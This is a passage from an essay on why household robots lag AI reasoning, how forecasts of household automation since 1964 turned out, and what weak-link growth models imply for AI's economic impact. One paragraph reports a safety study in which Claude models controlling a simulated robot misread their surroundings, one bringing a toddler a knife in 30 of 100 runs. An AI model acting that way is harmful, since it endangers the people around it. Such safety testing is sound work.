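Some evidence now bears on the first objection, though none of it comes from a fair sample of all tasks. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared people and three AI models on 100 puzzles of five types. It measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within a type, puzzles that were harder for people were also harder for the models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were hardest for the models and easier than average for people. The result therefore depends on which tasks the researcher compares, as Narayanan argued.

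*OSWorld 2.0 (2026)* tests AI agents on long computer tasks. The agents found 76 percent of the tasks that take a person more than two hours hard, compared with 44 percent of those that take less than half an hour. Work that is harder for people was thus usually harder for AI too. But only 11 percent of the short tasks were easy for the agents, which *OSWorld 2.0* attributes to the demands of perception and interaction. In *CogToM (2026)*, a benchmark on understanding other people's minds, language models scored below 30 percent on perception questions that human experts agreed on every time.

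The most direct comparison for housework comes from *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), which tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written descriptions and in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved safely in the written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often a real robot would make such mistakes.

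These results contradict the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for us is easy for AI, but they support Moravec's narrower claim about perception. Erdil also rejects the popular version, and argues that evolution hides a correlation between what is hard for us and what is hard for AI.

### What 2026 changed in the argument about reasoning

In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, and called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. His claim no longer holds in mathematics. Specialists had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for more than twenty years and on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160. Research mathematics is also open-ended, unlike chess. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique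 Games Conjecture for years, found that the conjecture's proof invents a completely new construction.

His suggestion that machines cannot learn abstract reasoning without an animal's perceptual abilities has also held up poorly. Language models learned to prove deep theorems while remaining poor at understanding a simulated kitchen. A weaker version might still be true, because the models learned from text written by people who can see and move, and may have absorbed common sense from it.

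Narayanan's point about feedback still stands. He suggests that AI struggles with legal reasoning because no one can instantly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments. Computers can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so a model can practise mathematics and coding with reliable feedback. This difference explains the successes of 2026 at least as well as the evolutionary argument does, and it implies slower progress in law and management. Narayanan has since argued, Fortune reports, that using AI responsibly at work can add layers of checking and supervision.

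Some of his examples of problems that are hard for everyone have also held up, including deciphering ancient scripts. AFP reported in October 2026 that people had used AI to solve dozens of historical ciphers, but a cipher usually hides a known language, while an undeciphered script may record an unknown one. He also mentions NP-complete problems, which computer scientists believe no program can solve efficiently in every case, and notes that researchers work on approximate versions instead. The Unique Games proof implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is just as hard.

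### The shortage of robot data

A rival explanation attributes the paradox to a shortage of recorded robot movements rather than to evolution. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings at the time was about one year long.

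At that rate of collection, Goldberg calculates, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. But the rate is unlikely to stay constant. If the stock of recordings grows by a factor g each year, it closes the gap after

n = ln(100,000) / ln(g)

years. That is about 17 years if the stock doubles annually and five if it grows tenfold. Tau's goal of 2,000 hours of home recordings a week would alone add about 12 years of data annually.

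The target may also be too high. A 30-year-old can fold shirts very well with only 30 years of experience, about one 3,000th of Goldberg's figure. Robots need so much more because they learn less efficiently, a difference Erdil attributes to evolution. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible, since better learning methods would reduce the data robots need, and more data would make up for inefficient learning.

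The type of data matters as well as the amount. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company built the Roomba, argues that current humanoids are learning from the wrong kind, because videos of hands don't capture touch. He notes that engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit speech, images and text before AI learned from them, but that nobody has a comparable way to record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and four times as long after an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips.

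Brooks thinks profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He cites the Robot Olympics challenges as one example of tasks beyond current methods, but Physical Intelligence's robots have since succeeded in about half of their attempts at such challenges.

Roboticists have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Goldberg thinks simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but poorly for those that handle objects. Friction and tiny deformations are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but extracting exact finger movements from two-dimensional images is also hard. He prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which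 he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its robots still drop a package a few times an hour, and package sorting is a far narrower task than tidying a kitchen.

Figure's trials suggest that Goldberg and Brooks may be too pessimistic about robots learning from people. The company's robots succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. However, Figure ran the test itself, on chores that need little fine touch. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also report GPT-6 Astra's successes at controlling robots, which suggest that knowledge from text and pictures carries over to controlling robots to some extent too.

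Running helps separate the two explanations. Moving on legs is older than skilled work with the hands and at least as important for survival, so on Erdil's argument it should be among the last abilities that robots acquire. But humanoids can already sprint and box, while laundry remains the real test, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). The data explanation fits better, because developers can use simulation to train robots to run. This evidence is not conclusive, since sprinting on a track is much easier than crossing a cluttered living room beside a child.

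The data explanation also partly fits vision. Object recognition improved suddenly once researchers had fast chips and millions of labelled pictures. But as Brooks points out, the networks they used copied a structure that neuroscientists had found in the brains of cats and monkeys, so part of the design came from evolution.

### What each explanation implies for housework

Newman adds a third obstacle, the robots' hands. Some have as many joints as a human hand or thousands of touch sensors, but none combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. This obstacle would remain even if robots had perfect data and learning methods.

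| Main obstacle | Chores that robots or software should do first | Chores that should come last | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that evolution tuned | Household management and paperwork | All work that needs skilled hands, with little difference between chores | Slow, unless someone finds a much better learning method |
| Scarce data | Chores that robots already do in large numbers, such as folding towels | Rare events, such as clearing up broken glass near a toddler | Possibly sudden, as with vision after 2012 |
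| Robot hands | Chores that need only a simple grip, such as picking up toys | Chores that depend on touch, such as washing wine glasses | Gradual, as hands improve |

The record so far fits the second and third rows better than the first. Towel folding came early, which fits both explanations, because companies can practise on thousands of towels and the task needs only hands that open and close and precision of one to three centimetres. Erdil's argument doesn't explain why towels came before dishes, since most adults can do both.

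All three explanations depend on the assumption that a machine has to do a chore roughly the way a person does it. That assumption has already failed for laundry. In 1900, a forecaster using Erdil's test would have predicted that washing clothes would be among the last chores to be automated, because it took skilled hands and most women could do it about equally well. The washing machine then did the job without imitating human hands.

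## 1964 to 2026: how forecasts of household automation turned out

People have been predicting when household robots would arrive since at least the 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. Most were too early, some by decades. Early forecasters also tended to expect robots to take over chores before computers could match people at reasoning, which is the opposite of what happened.

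### Robot servants by 1990

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military, asked experts about the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the method, called Delphi. Without meeting, the experts fill in a questionnaire, receive a summary of everyone's answers with the reasons for unusual ones, and may then revise their own. RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one of the four rounds. About half worked for RAND or consulted for it.

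The panel on automation forecast when robots would be widely used to collect refuse, inspect sewers and serve as "household slaves". Gordon and Helmer rank the panel's forecasts by median date. Robot services come after automatic decision-making in management, expected by 1979, and before a machine that could score above 150 on a standard IQ test, expected by 1990. The median expert therefore gave robot servants an even chance of arriving by a date between 1979 and 1990.

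Robot mowers went on sale in 1995 and robot vacuums in 2001, and neither does much of a servant's work. The 1964 panel also got the order of advances wrong. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while no robot can run a kitchen. Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning, would have given the panel a better ranking, but it wasn't formulated until the 1980s.

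The experts' answers varied around the median, but probably not by enough to make the forecast right. Gordon and Helmer found that the experts disagreed more about events that were further away. If the median answer was x years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about 2/3 x to 5/3 x years ahead. For robot services, this puts the later end of the range between 1989 and 2007, so roughly three in four experts would have expected them by 2007 at the latest.

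Gordon and Helmer's own summary is less definite. Their sketch of the year 2000 includes "many menial robot services", but household robots appear by name only in the sketch of 2100. The summary can therefore be read as making a forecast that failed long ago or one that still has 74 years left. Part of the problem is that a single item covered both sewer and kitchen work, although a robot that can inspect pipes is little evidence that another can wash dishes.

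RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) looks back at the exercise. Bauman credits the panels with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation, and counts the control of gravity as a miss. The article leaves out household robots, though Bauman notes that animals, which one panel had considered breeding for menial labour, do not do housework.

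Journalists made similar forecasts. *The Futurists*, a 1960s essay in Time about the year 2000, described experts at the Stanford Research Institute who imagined mechanical arms cooking and serving dinner from a weekly menu. Household robots would wash dishes, vacuum rugs, clean windows and cut the grass. The forecast for rugs and grass was right to within a year or so, if we count from when the robots went on sale rather than when most homes had one. Robots that cook and wash dishes have still not arrived.

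Isaac Asimov was more cautious, writing in August 1964 that robots would be "neither common nor very good" in 2014 (reprinted in The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet*, 2014). He thought IBM might exhibit a robot housemaid at a 2014 world's fair, and that it would be large, clumsy and slow. The Berkeley robot that took 25 minutes to fold a towel in 2010 fits that description fairly well. Asimov underestimated only simple machines such as robot vacuums, which millions of homes had by 2014.

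### Folding shirts as fast as a shop assistant

A forecast is easier to check when it specifies how well a machine must do the task. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The median answer gave a 50% chance within 5.6 years, or by early 2022.

Nobody met that condition in 2022. By Epoch AI's assessment, robots in 2026 still folded clothes several times more slowly than people. Dyna's napkin folder was closer to human speed, but napkins are much easier to fold than a shop's stock of shirts and trousers. The forecast was therefore at least four years too early, although it came from specialists in the field and concerned only what a machine could do, not whether anyone could afford it.

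By contrast, it is hard to see how Vint Cerf's forecast could have failed, because he didn't specify a number or a chore. In a 2014 answer published by Elon University, Cerf, a Google vice president, said he expected household robots to become more common by 2025. They did, thanks to robot vacuums and mowers.

### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks 2026) reviews it again in mid-2026. The household entry is a robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. Brooks expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035.

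Brooks reports that nobody has yet demonstrated such a robot, and he now thinks the 2030 and 2035 dates may have been too optimistic. He calls the many videos companies have published "humanoid theater", filmed in tidy sets with wide walkways and no people nearby. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes are better evidence than a video, but its robots finished only about half of the tasks. Tau's robots cannot climb stairs.

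Brooks also predicted that before 2028 no robot would physically help old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He has marked this as correct 18 months early because he knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of these things. He had hoped that governments would see the coming shortage of care workers and pay for the basic research, and says they have not.

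Some of this success comes from the form of the predictions. A "no earlier than" date can be wrong only if the robot appears too soon, so Brooks could have scored well by naming any distant year. Only one of his predictions relevant to housework also has a deadline. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. Still, in 2018 it was far from obvious that a robot able to cope with an ordinary house would not even reach the laboratory stage by 2026.

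### Sixty-five experts and seventeen chores

The most detailed forecast of household automation comes from a survey that Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Ochanomizu University in Tokyo ran between September 2020 and June 2021. They identified 285 AI experts in academia, corporate research and business, of whom 65 took part, 29 in the UK and 36 in Japan. They sought similar numbers of women and men because earlier studies of automation had treated experts as interchangeable.

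The researchers used a version of the Delphi method. They interviewed ten of the experts to settle the questions, then collected estimates in two rounds. For each of 17 tasks, the experts saw how much time people currently spend on it and then answered, for five and for ten years ahead, "what percentage of the time that currently goes into this task can be automated?" Automation meant any use of AI technology, in a very wide sense. In the second round, the experts read the averages and some anonymous explanations, and 57 of the 65 changed at least one answer. Their answers moved closer together, as those of RAND's automation panel had, but this does not make them more accurate.

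On average, the experts estimated that 27 percent of the time spent on a task would be automatable within five years and 39 percent within ten. The ten-year figure was 59 percent for grocery shopping, 44 percent for housework in general, 28 percent for care and 21 percent for physical childcare. *How susceptible is household work to automation?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, adds 50 percent for other shopping and around 46 percent for cooking, cleaning and washing up.

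Individual experts' ten-year averages ranged from 9 to 72 percent. People in corporate research and start-ups, who presumably knew most about turning a laboratory result into a product, were the least optimistic group at 35 percent, compared with 40 percent for academics and 42 percent for people in business.

British experts expected 42 percent automation within ten years and 32 percent within five, while Japanese experts expected 36 and 24 percent. Men were significantly more optimistic than women in the UK, as they usually are about technology, but more pessimistic than women in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert jobs have little experience of housework, so they see little demand for expensive machines to do it. Only 52 percent of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any domestic work, compared with 88 percent in the UK. The explanation is tentative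 because the groups were small and the experts were not a random sample.

The experts were also supposed to judge technical feasibility alone, but many did not. Most of the written explanations for low childcare estimates were about whether parents would accept a machine or how it would affect the child. One expert thought that most manual tasks could be automated in a suitable environment and that the real bottleneck was cost. The figure of 39 percent therefore mixes what experts thought machines could do with what they thought families would buy.

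### Checking the five-year forecast

The five-year forecasts came due between September 2025 and June 2026. Time diaries can test them if we read them as forecasts of time saved. The American diaries for 2025 are an imperfect test, because the experts were thinking about Britain and Japan and the survey's 27 percent figure weights every task equally. But the gap between the forecasts and the diaries is so large that these problems hardly matter.

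American women did about 25 hours of unpaid household work a week in 2025 and men about 17, using a definition comparable with 2005. If those totals were the result of a 27 percent fall over five years, women would have been doing about 34 hours in 2020 and men about 23, compared with 27.6 and 16.4 in 2005. Lockdowns may have added some cooking and childcare in 2020, but not enough to raise women's hours to about a quarter above their 2005 level.

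However, Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe the figures as estimates of where the technical frontier lies, not as a forecast of time saved. Such estimates are harder to check, but the best evidence suggests that the experts were too optimistic here as well. On generous assumptions, software might save an average man and woman up to five hours a week between them, and a robot vacuum might save them nearly two more. Together these would save about 15 percent of their 46 hours, a little over half of what the experts expected. More capable robots existed, but in Epoch AI's assessment none had reached even the pilot stage without human control.

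The ten-year forecasts reach their target dates between September 2030 and June 2031. In 2025, an American man and woman together spent an average of about two hours a day on cooking, washing up and indoor cleaning. If 46 percent of that time became automatable and every household used the machines fully, the total would fall to a little over an hour, a drop that would be easy to see in time-use diaries.

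### Estimates borrowed from paid jobs

*The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023), which involved several of the same researchers, reached a higher figure without using the expert panel's estimates. It divided unpaid work into 19 tasks, matched each with similar paid occupations, and used existing ratings of how likely those occupations were to be automated. It estimated that machines could save 50 to 60 percent of the total time people in Japan and the UK spend on unpaid work.

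The calculation for each task is

time after automation = time now × (1 − automation score)

The scores come from three sources. In Frey and Osborne's study of American jobs, machine-learning researchers rated 70 occupations by hand, and an algorithm extended the ratings to 632 others. The Nomura Research Institute applied the same method to Japanese jobs. Britain's Office for National Statistics instead estimated what share of the tasks in each English occupation could be automated.

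For cooking, which Hertog and colleagues matched with cooks, bakers and pastry chefs, the three scores are 0.80, 0.46 and 0.62. For physical childcare they are 0.08, 0.003 and 0.56. A parent who now spends 100 minutes a day washing, dressing and feeding a child would therefore still spend 92, almost 100 or 44 minutes, depending on the source. Hertog and colleagues also matched both shopping and household management with janitors, cleaners and maids, which is odd because a maid's job involves little of either.

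The three sources nevertheless give similar totals because their differences on individual tasks cancel out. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the Japanese and British scores both build on Frey and Osborne's work.

Frey and Osborne's scores, and Nomura's, are probabilities that a whole occupation can be automated, but Hertog and colleagues treat them as shares of time saved. They argue that the two converge when you add up many tasks. They therefore read a score of 0.76 for laundry as a 76 percent saving in time, although the original figure meant a 76 percent chance that machines could do all of it. The averages converge only if the tasks succeed or fail more or less independently. They probably don't, because one obstacle, such as the lack of good robot hands, would hold up cooking, laundry and washing up together.

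Hertog and colleagues warn that the scores may be at the high end for homes, since businesses can spread the cost of a machine over much more work. The horizon is also vague. Frey and Osborne wrote of "perhaps a decade or two", which means 2023 to 2033 if counted from their 2013 paper. A saving of 50 to 60 percent by then does not contradict the panel's 39 percent within ten years, but it is even further from what people recorded in the diaries.

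If the savings did arrive, women would gain most. On an average weekday, a Japanese woman aged 20 to 59 would save up to 3.5 hours and a British woman about 3, compared with 1.5 hours for a British man and one for a Japanese man. These scores also produced the estimate that automation could free 9.3 percent of women in Japan and 5.8 percent in the UK for paid work. The estimate counts a woman outside the labour market as a potential full-time worker if automation would leave her more than eight free hours between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and as a potential part-timer if it would leave her more than four. Hertog and colleagues call this an upper bound because people stay out of work for many other reasons.

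### Why the dates came too early

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer's panel: robot services in widespread use, including at home | 1979–1990 | Missed |
| Time: robots that vacuum, mow, cook and wash dishes | 2000 | About right for vacuuming and mowing, missed for the rest |
| Asimov: a slow, clumsy robot housemaid on show | 2014 | Right about the housemaid, too pessimistic about simple robots |
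| Grace and colleagues' respondents: laundry folded as well and as fast as a shop assistant does it | 2022 | Missed |
| Cerf: household robots more common | 2025 | Right, but vague |
| Brooks: no lab robot for almost any home before 2026 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues' panel: 27 percent of time automatable | 2025–2026 | Missed as time saved, probably too high as capability |

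The forecasts about difficult chores that were clearly wrong all predicted automation too early. The cautious forecasters, Asimov and Brooks, did best, though predicting that a machine won't arrive soon is usually safe when it takes decades to build.

One reason for the misses is that people treat a demonstration as nearly a product. After listing household robots, *The Futurists* described a computer and mechanical arm, built by Edward Fredkin's company, that could "see" a ball. Finding a ball must have looked like a good start on finding a plate, but sixty years later robots still have trouble with a full dishwasher. Even successful demonstrations take a long time to become products. Berkeley's robot folded towels in 2010, and companies took about 15 years to start selling robot towel folding to commercial laundries. Brooks gives the example of a 2019 film, released by a carmaker and a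 robot company, of a humanoid carrying a parcel from a van to a front step. He does not think robots are much closer to doing this reliably now.

The other common mistake is to read "automatable" as "automated". The experts surveyed had estimated how much housework machines would be able to do, but two summaries presented this as a forecast of how much less time families would spend on it. The University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated* (2023) has an accurate headline, but its text says the experts expected time spent on grocery shopping to "fall by nearly 60%". CORDIS went further and opened its summary by promising almost 40 percent less time on unpaid domestic work.

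The difference between the two is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of a task that machines can do, m the share of households that own the machine, and u the share of the possible saving that owners actually keep:

fall in average time = a × m × u

The experts' figure for cleaning is a 46 percent saving in time. If 41 percent of homes bought the machine, as with dishwashers in the UK, and owners kept three-quarters of the saving because they spent the rest preparing the room or cleaning more often, average cleaning time would fall by 14 percent. It would fall by 46 percent only if every household bought the machine at once and nobody's standards rose, which has not happened with any appliance in this history.

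### Forecasts still open

In 2026, CBS News collected several forecasts about humanoid robots that cannot all be right. The table lists them with the other forecasts about household automation that are not yet due.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Koch, Tau Robotics | 1,000 robot cleanings a week in San Francisco | 2027 |
| Alexander Koch, Tau Robotics | Robots that need no remote technicians | 2028 or 2029 |
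| Brooks | No product that can get around almost any US home | Before 2030 (expensive), before 2035 (affordable) |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues' panel | 39 percent of the time on an average task automatable | 2030–2031 |
| Zornitsa Todorova, Barclays | "Meaningful adoption" of humanoids at least five years away | No earlier than 2031 |
| Ken Goldberg, Berkeley | Science good enough for robots to clean homes effectively | About 2036 |
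| Morgan Stanley | Nearly a billion humanoid robots worldwide | 2050 |

Koch and Goldberg disagree most directly, with dates seven or eight years apart. Koch sells the service and needs investors to believe in the earlier date, but he has access to recordings from real homes that outsiders lack. Todorova's forecast covers humanoids in general, most of which work in industry, so it could come true while homes still have almost none. To reach Morgan Stanley's figure, the number of humanoids would have to grow by more than half every year for 25 years from the 15,000 that companies deployed in 2025, and the bank says adoption in homes depends on much lower prices and wider acceptance.

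Koch's forecast will also be the hardest to score. Brooks has had this problem with Waymo's taxis, which have no driver but rely on remote staff to guide them when they get stuck and on gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open. He eventually relaxed his definition of driverless to count them. Tau could have each operator watch a dozen robots instead of steering one, or do without operators by limiting the robots to vacuuming and wiping. Either change might let the company announce that its robots work alone. To test that claim, we would need to know how many minutes of human work, including remote supervision, go into each hour of cleaning, and which chores the robots no longer attempt.

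## 2025 and 2026: what the household record implies for AI timelines

A forecaster might argue from the household record that AI, as another labour-saving technology, will take decades to change the economy, however good the models become. The argument would be that washing machines took about 40 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of American homes, that housewives' hours barely fell in the meantime, and that robots that can fold towels still cannot run a kitchen.

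Even if the household record is accurate, it could be a poor guide to AI timelines. Homes may be slow to automate for reasons that don't apply to firms, which have wage bills and competitors. AI could also transform the economy through office work and research without automating housework.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made the general case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change almost everything, but slowly. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: methods are invented, products are built on them, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. They expect use in safety-critical work to lag decades behind the technology.

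The household record supports treating these stages separately. The mapping technique in the Roomba 900 was about 20 years old when home robots began to use it, and towel folding took about 15 years to get from Berkeley's laboratory to commercial laundries. Chatbots spread much faster, but most people used them lightly. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, cites 2024 figures in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

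The theory is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2025 that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore don't count against the theory. Only evidence about how AI is used could, and so far that evidence fits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that growth is average, American unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable.

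A much faster change would probably look the same at the start, however. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, points out that labour statistics showing little change are consistent with both small effects and the beginning of very large ones. Official figures may also miss some of the change. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that US growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because the statistics leave out most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the United States. It also reports that one in five American workers now gives AI some work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

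In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that self-improving AI would still face obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation and the need to reorganise work. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan allowed an exception, defending their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Their critics think the discontinuity is close. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists.

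### How much the slow tasks hold back

Economists call a more precise version of the argument for slow change "weak links." The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, failed in the cold, and the quality of every other part made no difference. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production works similarly. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which one.

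The size of the effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which plays the role that ε played in the earlier model of the home. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that σ is below 1, so that no amount of one task can fully replace another. If all tasks have equal weight and y is the amount of each task that gets done, total output is

Y = [average of y^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

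When σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and the outer one is also −1, so this becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

Suppose y is 1 for every task at the start, so Y is also 1. Then machines take over a share s of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantities. For those tasks 1/y falls to zero. For the others it is still 1, so the average of 1/y is 1 − s, and output rises to

Y = 1/(1 − s)

This assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks stop working. If they spread out evenly over the remaining tasks instead, each remaining task has 1/(1 − s) times as many workers. Its 1/y falls to 1 − s, the average falls to (1 − s)², and

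Y = 1/(1 − s)²

If machines take over half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output can at most double, or quadruple if every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. For any σ below 1 and any share s of tasks automated, the limit is [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)) if displaced workers don't move and [1/(1 − s)]^(1/(1 − σ)) if they all do.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, other labour fixed | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, other labour fixed | σ = 0.5, workers move |
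|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

Real tasks don't have equal weights, so Jones and Tonetti weight each task by its share of total cost. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. By their calculation, making unlimited software free would add about 2 percent to GDP if σ is 0.5, and less if σ is 0.3.

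We can also apply the formula to a home. On generous assumptions, software could take over about five of the 46 hours a week that an average man and woman together spend on household activities, shopping and care, so s is about 0.11. With σ at 0.5, perfect software would raise what the household produces by at most 12 percent, because the couple would still have to do chores such as cooking. The gain would be 26 percent if they spent every hour they saved on those other chores.

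But unautomated housework does not hold down GDP in this way, because GDP leaves it out. Korinek and colleagues exclude household production from their scenarios for this reason. Unpaid work limits measured growth only by taking up time that people could spend in paid jobs. GDP in 2050 will depend far more on whether paid cooks, cleaners, builders and nurses still do similar work by hand than on whether families still fold their own shirts.

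The formula also gives the size of the gain but not its speed. If output quadruples over 20 years, the economy grows by about 7 percent a year, far above anything the United States has sustained. If quadrupling takes 50 years, growth is under 3 percent a year. So weak links are compatible with a transformation, provided automation is fast and covers a lot of work.

### From the limit to a growth rate

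American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), Timothy Taylor quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

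Jones and Tonetti measured this slow response. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and its answers imply that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Most of the gain from automating a task comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at it while people barely do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They call their measure of automation "heroic", and the estimate depends heavily on it. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap for private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

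They then ran the model forward in two versions. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which means that the model stops making sense.

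Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably do for several more decades include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Families provide similar care without pay. In the slow version, whether machines ever learn such tasks hardly matters for growth, because an economy in which people always keep 3 percent of the tasks grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything. In the fast version, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but falls back to about half a percent a year if people keep that 3 percent.

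Economists and AI developers disagree mainly about which version is closer to the truth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI capabilities but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a critique of Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

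Korinek and colleagues cover much of this range with three scenarios for 2030, all with σ at 0.5. GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Diane Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) gives the corresponding growth rates as 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The model leaves out robotics, so even 15 percent growth requires no progress on laundry. That omission is also largely why the scenarios stop at 2030. They have no probabilities attached.

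The extreme scenario would change housework anyway. In it, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher. An office worker who pays a cleaner would find the cleaner about 50 percent more expensive relative to their own pay. That would give them more reason to buy a robot or to clean the house themselves.

### Growth without robots

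In *Consequences of automating remote work*, written for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett begins by noting that robots able to clean a whole suburban house still seem years away. He then asks what would happen if AI automated only the work that people can do from home on a computer. He used a language model to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. With σ at 0.5, and half of the displaced workers moving to other work, the economy roughly doubles, close to the 1.9 times that the formulas above give. With σ at 10, it grows more than tenfold.

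Barnett considers the larger figure more likely, mostly because of the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, and GDP fell by only about 9 percent, so he concludes that remote tasks can readily replace work done in person. This inference is weak, because an accountant who moved from an office to home was still doing the same tasks, which doesn't show that more accounting can make up for fewer nurses. Barnett concedes that the fall may have been small because many tasks were suitable for remote work all along. His other evidence is that college graduates and other workers substitute for each other fairly easily, with most estimates of the elasticity between 1 and 3. But graduates can do physical work if necessary and AI in a data centre cannot, so these estimates may overstate how easily AI could replace work done in person.

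*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Barnett's estimate also assumes that remote tasks are largely the same as automatable ones. This assumption looks safer in December 2026 than it did when he wrote. Erdil also predicted that most remote work would come early in the order of automation, and software and mathematics have followed that order.

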